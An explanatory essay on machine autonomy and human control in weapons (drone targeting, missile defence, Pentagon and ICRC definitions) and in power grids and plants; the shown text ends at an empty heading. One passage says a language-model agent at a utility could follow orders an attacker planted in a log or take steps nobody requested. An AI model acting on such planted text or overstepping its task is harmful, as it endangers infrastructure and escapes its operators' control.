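# Machine autonomy in weapons and critical infrastructure, and the case for human control

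## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Machine autonomy is a technical system's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. In weapons, the disputed task is choosing whom or what to attack. In critical infrastructure (the power grids, waterworks, pipelines and chemical plants that a society cannot do without), it is operating equipment, such as opening valves, starting turbines or cutting off a faulty line. Neither kind of delegation is new. In the nineteenth century, navies laid mines that exploded on contact, and power companies have relied on automatic circuit breakers for about a hundred years. But software can now do more of these tasks, and in surroundings its designers know less well, so governments, armed forces, companies and campaigners are arguing about which decisions a person should keep. They often misunderstand each other because they use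 "autonomous", "in the loop" and "human control" to mean different things.

### The parts of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided decisions into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function separately. On a warship, a radar may detect an object, software may classify it as a missile and the interceptor may steer itself, so that an officer only chooses whether to fire. At a small waterworks, a technician could instead draw the water sample and set the pump, while a program calculates the chlorine dose to use.

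Automation also comes in degrees. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale that later researchers borrowed heavily. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and performs it if the person approves; one step up, it performs the action unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. A system can be rated on this scale separately for each of the four functions. It might be high on sensing and low on choosing, a difference that the single word "autonomous" hides.

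The profile matters because a person who keeps only the choice depends on the machine for everything that informs it. If the warship's software has labelled an airliner as a missile, the officer still decides, but on false information. People tend to accept such information even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. The model is better for describing automation than for predicting its effects, though. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow researcher Kaber, largely share his doubts about the evidence for predictions based on levels of automation, including his point that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

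### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses a coarser scale with three positions. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the specific action. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets by itself. An operator must still make the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). On a power grid, the equivalent is a control-room program that recommends disconnecting a line and waits for the dispatcher to confirm.

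A system with a human *on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can work this way. Automatic generation control on a power grid also works this way, adjusting the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand while dispatchers watch.

*Out of the loop* means nobody can intervene in time. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. On a power grid, a protection relay detects a short circuit and signals a breaker to open, usually within about a tenth of a second.

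The distinction between a human "on" the loop and one "out of" it is less clear than the labels suggest. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classes Phalanx as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is far below the machine's. The Pentagon instead asks whether designers gave operators the means to halt an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The same gun can meet both descriptions. To be on the loop, an operator needs time to intervene as well as a switch. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on radar six kilometres away, the crew has twenty seconds, which may be enough to stop one mistaken shot but is certainly not enough to judge ten.

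The American military is considering a move along this scale. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, draws on the journalists' review of a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as humans initiating actions and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the doctrine's passage concerns the future.

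### The "select and engage" test

Much of the debate starts from a definition by the US Department of Defense. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To engage a target is to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank possible targets for the operator, time the shot, and steer itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance).

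The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, applies nearly the same test. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC worries that, as a result, the user will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

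Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. Read literally, both cover landmines, because a pressure plate or tripwire sets off the mine and the person who lays it does not choose the victim. The Department of Defense avoids that result by excluding mines from the directive, but this exclusion only determines which policy applies and does not establish that mines are under human control.

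Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the sensor in the nose switches on. The Pentagon still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the sensor's view at that moment. The classification therefore depends on what the crew knows about the area of sea where the sensor will switch on. If the crew fires the same missile into a busy shipping lane, its sensor may lock on to a vessel that nobody chose.

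A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then crashes into it. One example, Harpy, finds targets by matching radar signals against a stored list. This takes no machine learning, yet Just Security calls Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Other loitering munitions leave the choice of target to a person. Operators piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise, from a radar's signal to a truck or a man in a camera image. The ICRC stresses that AI also makes the weapon harder to predict, especially when the same input can produce different outputs.

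Some cases are hard to decide even for someone who accepts the test. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group, and rules out a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The commander chose the formation, but software would be deciding which tanks in the area had belonged to it. An observer also can't always tell a weapon's category from its hardware. If the Altius works as its maker describes, the drone could operate with more autonomy, but the company and its customer have chosen to run it as semi-autonomous.

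### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande used the occasion to propose a new definition of an autonomous weapon in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the directive's phrase "select and engage" describes a function without specifying what kind of system performs it. Software can already merge sensor feeds and assign targets across a whole force of drones, and they expect it soon to do so without an operator in the loop. The software would then select the targets and the drones would only strike them, yet officials still look for autonomy in the drone. Bondar and Mande would count as an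 autonomous weapon any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

This would bring that software under duties the directive now applies to weapons. The department would have to test it against opponents who try to deceive it, give operators a clear way to switch it off, and check that attacks stay within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials would also have to approve some programs. Bondar and Mande urge American forces to start experimenting with autonomy at once, and they regard proper evaluation as part of expanding it.

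The 2023 text arguably already covers more than the proposal implies. It defines an operator as a person, so if software picks the target a drone attacks, no operator has selected that target. The combination of drone and software is therefore autonomous, whichever part picks the target. On that reading, the proposal would add less, but it would still require officials to examine the software in its own right, whatever drones it commanded.

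Its breadth is a bigger difficulty. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which goes beyond their own definition and could include a program that only recommends targets to an officer. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI by use, from processing intelligence to controlling swarms, and argue that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. A program that recommends targets needs safeguards against an officer's misplaced trust, while one that launches attacks needs limits on where and when it may do so. Putting both in one category could obscure that difference, though leaving the software out altogether seems worse.

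### Control and protection in plants and grids

Industry has no equivalent of "select and engage". Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers that handle documents and payments. At the lowest level, a controller reads a sensor and adjusts a device, for instance moving a steam valve to hold a reactor at a set temperature. At the level above, supervisory control collects readings from a whole site or region, displays them on screens, and lets operators change the controllers' set values or send commands to distant equipment.

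Engineers also install devices to stop equipment. The protection relay does this for a power line. A safety instrumented system does it for a plant, shutting off the feed if pressure passes a limit, whatever the ordinary controls are commanding. It has its own sensors, logic and valves so that one fault cannot disable both the control and the protection. These devices act with no human in the loop, and few people object. The harder disputes are about the software that decides how to run the equipment, where the kind of software matters a good deal.

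A *fixed rule* is the simplest way to hand a decision to a machine. For example, a relay can be set to open a breaker if the current exceeds a limit for longer than a set time. An engineer can read the rule and reproduce any error, but the rule fails in situations its author did not foresee. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because the combination of high current and low voltage fell within its settings, although the line had no short circuit. American and Canadian investigators found that losing this line started the uncontrolled spread of that day's blackout, which cut off power to some 50 million people.

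An *optimiser* searches for the best action according to a formula. To schedule power stations, it minimises the total cost Σ cᵢ(pᵢ), where cᵢ is the cost of producing the amount pᵢ at station i. The amounts must add up to demand, and every station and line must stay within its limits. An optimiser typically fails by correctly solving a badly stated problem. If someone has entered a line's limit too high, the cheapest schedule may load the line right up to the false limit, and the result will look normal.

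A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator. It can exploit patterns too hard for people to specify, but what it has learned is stored as thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. It may fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on, often without warning, and testing can cover only a sample of the conditions it might meet.

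A *language-model agent* is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and connected tools to plan and carry out a series of steps. At a utility, it might read maintenance logs, draft a switching plan and send the commands. It can misread an instruction, follow orders that an attacker has planted in a log, or take a step that nobody requested. Suppliers are offering armies similar systems. Just Security notes that the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and execute multi-step actions, and says it is unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

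These systems need different safeguards. Rereading the settings is a useful check on a relay but not on a neural network. An agent needs tight limits on which commands it can send.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

A person can have a place in the loop without having any real influence. The British government had given assurances that weapons would remain under human control, and in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy, the British campaign group Article 36 asked what that control consisted of. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Its reasoning, as it later explained, was that force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. The phrase spread quickly through the diplomatic talks on autonomous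 weapons. In its fuller sense, it means that people must understand, limit and answer for what a weapon does.

The United States prefers a different standard. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding to send a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, without judging each target. "Appropriate" also has no fixed minimum. Just Security reports that American diplomats at the United Nations defended this vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. That is a fair point about a gun defending a ship at sea, since requiring approval for every shot could lose the ship. Critics can answer that if the standard adapts to every setting, nobody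 can show that a commander has breached it. Supporters of "meaningful" human control want a minimum that applies everywhere, but they have not agreed on what it should be.

### Speed, reversibility and known conditions

Three questions help in judging whether to delegate a particular decision to a machine, in a weapon or a power station. *How fast must the decision be?* If a person has time to think, the machine's speed is no reason to leave that person out. *Can it be reversed?* Operators can often reconnect a power line within minutes, though this does not undo injuries the outage caused, and nobody can recall a missile that has hit. *How well are the conditions known in advance?* Engineers can list most of the faults a relay will have to handle, but an army cannot list everything that might move through a town.

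The protection relay does well on all of them, despite its failure in 2003. A landmine does badly because nothing about it requires haste, the injury is permanent, and whoever lays it cannot know who will walk there in ten years. Harpy may have hours in the air, which is enough time to consult a person if the radio link holds. Its designers can specify the radar signal but not who is standing next to the antenna. Phalanx is harder to judge because it has to fire within seconds and cannot take the shot back. The argument for letting it fire on its own rests almost wholly on the navy's confidence that only a missile will come at the ship so low and so fast.

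## Why do armed forces want weapons that attack without a person's approval?

Officers and manufacturers who want more autonomy in weapons mostly give four reasons. An attack may come too fast for anyone to approve each shot. An enemy may jam the radio link to the weapon. There may be more weapons than people to operate them. And a machine can go where a soldier would probably die. Speed is the oldest of these arguments, and navies accepted it decades ago for ships under missile attack.

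### Speed

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, so that the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar for as long as possible. Geometry gives the distance at which the radar can first detect one. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the Earth's surface about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by using a radius four-thirds of the real one. With height in metres and distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12√h. The missile's own height adds to the range in the same way, so the full distance is:

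d ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile)

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second covers that distance in about 32 seconds.

Suppose ten such missiles arrive together and an officer needs five seconds to examine each one and approve a shot. Ten approvals would take 50 seconds. The crew has less than the full 32 seconds for approvals, because the radar takes a moment to confirm what it has detected and an interceptor takes time to reach its target. If those steps take 12 seconds, the officer has 20 left, enough to approve four shots.

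The result depends on the assumptions, and a navy can change some of them. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of the older Exocet, would cover the same distance in 92 seconds, which is long enough for all ten approvals. A radar on a helicopter 1,000 metres up could detect the supersonic missile at about 140 kilometres, nearly three minutes before impact. But a navy can't keep a helicopter in the air all the time, and the attacker chooses when to fire and how many missiles to send.

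Armed forces have long used automatic modes that let weapons fire without a person's approval. The Phalanx gun has protected American ships in this way since 1980. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, has a longer range. Its crew can set it to fire only with their approval, or let it fire at anything that matches criteria they entered beforehand, such as speed, height and heading. The US Army's Patriot system also has an automatic mode, chiefly for ballistic missiles, but Patriot batteries also shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003.

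The officer who switches Aegis to automatic approves in advance a shot at anything that flies like a missile near the ship, until someone switches the mode off. The argument from speed therefore supports replacing the approval of each shot with this one decision, while people keep control of the criteria and the switch.

Ukraine is now applying the idea on land. Its air force says that automated gun turrets with computer vision have made their first interceptions of Russian drones, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Romanian newspaper report from October 2026. The drones they shot down include the jet-powered Geran-5, which cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour according to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in Adevărul's December report *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. A gun with a range of one kilometre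 would have six to eight seconds to stop it. "Automated" could still mean that a soldier releases each burst, but there is little time to do so.

### Jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link is most likely to fail close to the target. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers cut off Ukraine's own drones. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

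Terminal guidance software takes over the steering before the drone loses its link to the pilot. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, searches for a target on an enlarged image and locks on to it. The software then steers the drone, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives. Another module, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. A jammer with a range of 300 metres then cuts the link too late to stop the attack, because the drone no longer needs a signal and, at 100 kilometres an hour, covers that distance in 11 seconds.

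A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched the company test this outside Kyiv. The pilot picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor confirmed that the drone had locked on to the car, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew there by itself. The company's Lupynis drone can do this over the last 500 metres of a flight, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it.

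Such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. If the pilot locks on to the wrong truck, the drone will hit it, and once the link is gone nobody can call the drone back, just as nobody can call back an artillery shell.

Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, one hit would take about 1.3 drones instead of 7. Her evidence is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. She gives no test data, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in a high number.

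Highly skilled pilots would gain less from the software because, according to her report, they already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand. At 40 per cent they need 2.5 drones for each hit, and the software would save them about half their drones, compared with four-fifths for an average crew. A "hit" here means landing within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, so the drone will probably strike the tank, though perhaps not where the armour is thin. Still, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, which matters to an army that has lost many of its experienced pilots or never had enough.

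Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 of them definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

### Numbers

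A single FPV drone strike takes three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande's 2026 paper for CSIS, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones now fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claims that drones make over 95 per cent of strikes, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET's report *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*. Fedorov launched the country's drone programme and has reason to stress its success, but the two figures may also count different things.

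At three to six people per drone, flying a thousand drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has good reason to shrink the crews.

Most of that work, however, is flying, watching and preparing, and only the commander decides whether to attack. Software can take over much of the flying and watching while a person still makes that decision. The Kolibri 10, a Ukrainian drone that went on sale with an AI module in autumn 2026, works this way. As its manufacturer explains in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the software finds possible targets and marks each with a rectangle, including some the pilot might have missed. The drone homes in only after the operator confirms the attack.

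A shortage of crews is a good argument for automating the pilot's job but a weak one for automating the commander's, because approving targets need not take many people. A commander who spent 30 seconds on each target could decide on 120 in an hour. Approval becomes a bottleneck when dozens of drones find targets in the same minute, which is again a problem of speed.

### Risk to one's own soldiers

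A drone has no crew to rescue if it is lost. On the night of 2 April 2026 the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran. Bondar and Mande report that the operation to bring its two crew members home involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

The concern is more pressing for Ukraine. Bondar's interviewees in the armed forces and the arms industry repeatedly said their central aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi in the north-east, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived drove back behind Ukrainian lines. People steered them by remote control throughout.

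Fedorov wants to go further. On 26 September 2026, about two months after President Zelenskyy dismissed him, he announced a private venture called "Army of Robots" at a conference in Lviv. He describes it as an "ecosystem" that will invest in companies, run its own projects and test the results with the military. According to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, he hopes that a humanoid robot will kill an enemy soldier within six months, and that an assault without infantry will succeed within twelve. It is unclear how such an assault would differ from the one at Lyptsi, unless robots also held the ground afterwards, which soldiers have had to do so far.

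None of this requires a weapon that chooses its own targets. A soldier who steers a robot from a bunker is out of the line of fire whether or not the robot can act by itself. In the video that accompanied Fedorov's announcement, people control the machines from a safe distance. Autonomy adds protection when the link fails or when the operators are in danger, as FPV pilots often are because the enemy tries to find and attack them. A pilot who can lock on and leave, or who needs one flight instead of seven, is exposed for less time and can still choose the target.

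### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Both armies use drones that steer themselves to a target a person has picked. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. The developers say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is harder to judge. The best-known candidate is Russia's V2U drone. Bondar and Mande call it "fully autonomous" and write that Russia is already fielding such systems in Ukraine. Yet in the same paper they write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and that Russia has only come closest. ("Edge" means on board the drone itself.)

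The two claims can both be true only if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande call a machine end-to-end autonomous if it receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies a target, and decides how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much broader. It includes a drone that follows a route planned by a person, then picks out a truck and attacks it on its own.

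The V2U may well meet that lower standard. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the drone can search for and select targets with an onboard computer. Investigators can learn from a wreck which computer and software a drone carried, but it is much harder to establish whether the software or a Russian operator chose what it hit on a particular flight. The public evidence is therefore too weak to call the V2U fully autonomous, or to conclude that Russia has no autonomous weapons.

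Russia is now also using autonomous guidance to get larger drones past jamming, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy on military technology. On 2 December 2026 it launched 35 jet-powered drones, almost all of them at Kyiv, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). The city's mayor reported eight dead, and 47 people were injured. Kyiv has one system that jams satellite navigation and another that jams radio control. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, reports that Beskrestnov told the *Financial Times* what such a drone does when Ukraine jams it. Its standard program keeps it searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere.

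Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, and his account doesn't establish whether a person or the software chooses the target. If the drone carries an image of one power station and keeps looking for it, a person has chosen the target and the drone is having trouble finding it, but the software is choosing if the drone will accept any large building. Ukrainian intelligence says the Geran-5 also carries mobile-phone modems, so an operator may be able to take part in some flights. Nobody has shown how many of the deaths on 2 December resulted from autonomous targeting, since some of the drones came down in the city after Ukrainian forces had hit them.

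Research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the investigative firm Molfar found that some Russian drone designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026). In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, says that Russia uses AI-equipped Geran drones against Kyiv and smaller Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia, but that their target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. A deputy commander of Ukraine's air force has said that it is difficult to assess how much Russia uses AI.

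An older case from Libya remains unresolved for similar reasons. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there the year before, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, among the weapons used and said it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not document a particular attack in that mode or attribute a particular death to it, though many newspapers took the report as describing the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Without flight records, outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

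### How far the reasons reach

A reason can explain why an army wants autonomy without justifying all the autonomy it ends up with. The need for missile defence supports automatic fire only at objects, near what they threaten, and while the attack lasts. The case weakens when friendly aircraft are nearby. Within those limits, the argument can also apply on land. The Fourth Law plans small sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. The argument does not extend to soldiers on foot. At five kilometres an hour, they take twelve minutes to cross a kilometre of open ground, which gives a person time to look at them.

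Jamming is a reason to let a drone finish an attack on its own after a person has picked the target. If the link fails before then, designers can have the drone do something other than attack. VGI-9 has a cruise-control mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area, after which the pilot can resume the search. A drone could also return or come down in open country. If Beskrestnov is right about the drones over Kyiv, Russian designers responded to jamming by letting the drones hit whatever they find, though jamming did not force them to make that choice.

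Crew shortages and the wish to protect soldiers mostly support remote control and automatic flying. None of these reasons alone justifies sending a weapon to search a wide area for people to attack.

### Distance, decoys and swarms

Supporters of more autonomy can reply that this conclusion fits short flights by single drones and will not last. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that enemy systems could make decisions in microseconds, while human control "takes minutes, hours and sometimes days". He argued that an army that refused to delegate the decision would lose. Azhnyuk sells such drones. A pilot can confirm a target in seconds, so the longer delays he mentions sound like the time orders take to pass through several headquarters. But the reply is serious if the person cannot be reached or has too many targets to consider.

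The case for such weapons is strongest when the target is far away. Suppose a commander sends a drone against a mobile missile launcher 400 kilometres away. At 500 kilometres an hour, the drone arrives after 48 minutes. By then, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 48 kilometres of where it started. If the drone has no link to its operators, it must find and attack the launcher on its own, or the mission fails. But a circle of that radius covers about 7,200 square kilometres and may contain many other trucks, which the drone could attack by mistake.

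Fixed targets don't create this problem. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One operator told Bondar that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, covering the target and the flight minute by minute. His target was more than 1,250 kilometres away, yet he described steering the final approach largely by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell Bondar how the drone stays in contact.

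Decoys strengthen the case for letting a drone switch targets on its own. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns. A drone that has locked on to one will be wasted unless its software can recognise the fake and switch to a real target, possibly after losing its link to the operator. Bondar expects AI to be good at this, but she also lists decoys among the things that confuse target-recognition software, and developers have to keep retraining it as the disguises change. Mistaking an inflatable tank for a real one wastes a cheap drone, but software that can also pick a replacement target may mistake a farm vehicle for a military one and kill the driver.

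An attacker using a swarm faces the same shortage of time for approvals as a ship's crew. If fifty drones reach a battlefield within a minute and each approval takes five seconds, approving all their attacks would take more than four minutes. When Bondar wrote in 2025, Ukraine had carried out only small experiments with true swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves. If they become common, software will have to divide up the targets. But an attacker, unlike a ship's crew, can usually choose when to act. A commander can study an enemy column beforehand, approve an attack on it and set limits on area and time. That works less well once the column scatters, and people elsewhere on the front may die while the commander waits for a better moment.

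Together, these conditions justify more autonomy than any one does alone. An army facing jammed links, moving launchers and many decoys has a reasonable argument for weapons that search for a specific kind of military equipment in areas where little else resembles it.

Supporters need a further argument to extend this to people. That argument is probably strongest in the strip between the trenches in eastern Ukraine, where nearly all civilians have left and almost anyone who moves is a soldier. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, can already recognise infantry as well as tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and can lock on from a kilometre away. But recognising a soldier is not enough, because some soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. Bondar's report opens by quoting a captured Russian who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldier until he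 surrendered.

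## Why do companies let software run power grids and industrial plants?

Some decisions on power grids, as on warships, must be made too quickly for a person, although on a grid the time limit comes from physics. Companies have no alternative to automation in those cases. They also automate to save money, often where a person would have had ample time to decide. That is a choice, and its risks may fall on other people.

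### When a power station fails

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of current a second, and the large generators turn in step with it. Their heavy rotors store energy like flywheels. When a power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing as much power as before. For the first moments, energy stored in the other generators' rotors covers the shortfall, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls.

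How fast it falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Engineers write S for the combined rating of the connected generators and H for the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that much power. The total store is H × S. Because the energy of a rotor varies with the square of its speed, losing 1 per cent of the speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy, which is why a 2 appears in the formula:

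rate of fall = f₀ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power. Suppose a system of 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, roughly equivalent to gigawatts here) with an H of 4 seconds loses 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency falls at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take 3.8 seconds to fall from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, when British relays start the first of eight stages of cutting off customers to save the rest of the system.

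Solar panels have no rotor, and modern wind turbines connect through electronics that separate their rotors from the grid's frequency. If they replace enough heavy turbines to halve H to 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 48.8 Hz in 1.9 seconds. Both figures assume that nothing else responds in the meantime. An engineer who took five seconds to read the alarm and approve a response would be too late either way. Britain last reached that threshold on 9 August 2019, when, according to *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021), the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers.

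Batteries can respond in time. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand in Britain, pays their owners for a service called Dynamic Containment. The controller on each battery measures the frequency and sets the output by a fixed rule. The battery does nothing while the frequency is within 0.015 Hz of normal. It delivers 5 per cent of its contracted power at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, and its output then rises in a straight line to 100 per cent at 0.5 Hz. It must reach full power within a second of a 0.5 Hz deviation. In the first example, the frequency passes 49.5 Hz after 1.6 seconds, so the batteries are at full power by 2.6 seconds, when the frequency is still about 49.2 Hz or higher. In the second, they have until 1.8 seconds to reach full power, and the frequency could already be down to 48.9 Hz by then.

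People make their decisions before and after the fault. NESO's staff work out in advance how much battery response to buy, much as a ship's crew enters the criteria for Aegis before an attack. They also have time to deal with slower problems. Keith Bell's *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) gives the example of an overhead line carrying a current it can bear for 20 minutes but not indefinitely. If the control room reduces the flow within that time, no harm should follow. The argument from physics therefore applies to the first seconds after a fault, but much less to the rest of a control room's daily work.

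### A saving that shortens the deadline

The number of seconds available depends partly on money. In the first example, H × S is 120 GVA-seconds, the minimum stored energy, or inertia, that NESO has required on the British system since June 2024. When too few heavy machines are running to meet this minimum, NESO pays to change which plants operate. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) proposed lowering the minimum to 102 GVA-seconds, to save an estimated £96 million a year, and buying another 200 megawatts of battery response for about £3.2 million.

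The new minimum follows from the formula. NESO plans for the sudden loss of a unit producing 1.8 gigawatts, which would take about 12 GVA-seconds of stored energy with it and leave 90. The frequency would then fall at 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 90), or 0.5 Hz per second, the fastest fall NESO allows. A faster fall might trip the protection on other generators and make the shortage worse. At 0.5 Hz per second, the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 2.4 seconds if nothing responded.

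The plan replaces some of the heavy machines' inertia with control software. The energy regulator Ofgem asked Bell, a professor at the University of Strathclyde, for an independent review, and he broadly agreed that the replacement need not raise the risk unduly. He wrote that any store of energy will do if it is large enough and responds quickly enough. But a rotor releases its energy without a measurement or a command, whereas a battery's controller has to detect the change and then act correctly. Bell also warned that many devices may run similar software and so share the same mistake.

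Ofgem refused the plan in December 2025 and asked for better evidence of how NESO had checked its simulations against real events and where its probabilities came from. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) records its approval on 28 May 2026, after NESO had supplied the evidence and slowed the change. NESO will first go down to 110 GVA-seconds and stay there for at least ten weeks, instead of the five it had proposed, before deciding whether to go down to 102. With the extra batteries, NESO expects the frequency to fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years.

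NESO recovers these costs from network users, so the saving should eventually reach electricity customers, who would also suffer in a blackout. A private company that automates its plant may keep the saving while its neighbours bear much of the risk.

### Staff, distance and fuel

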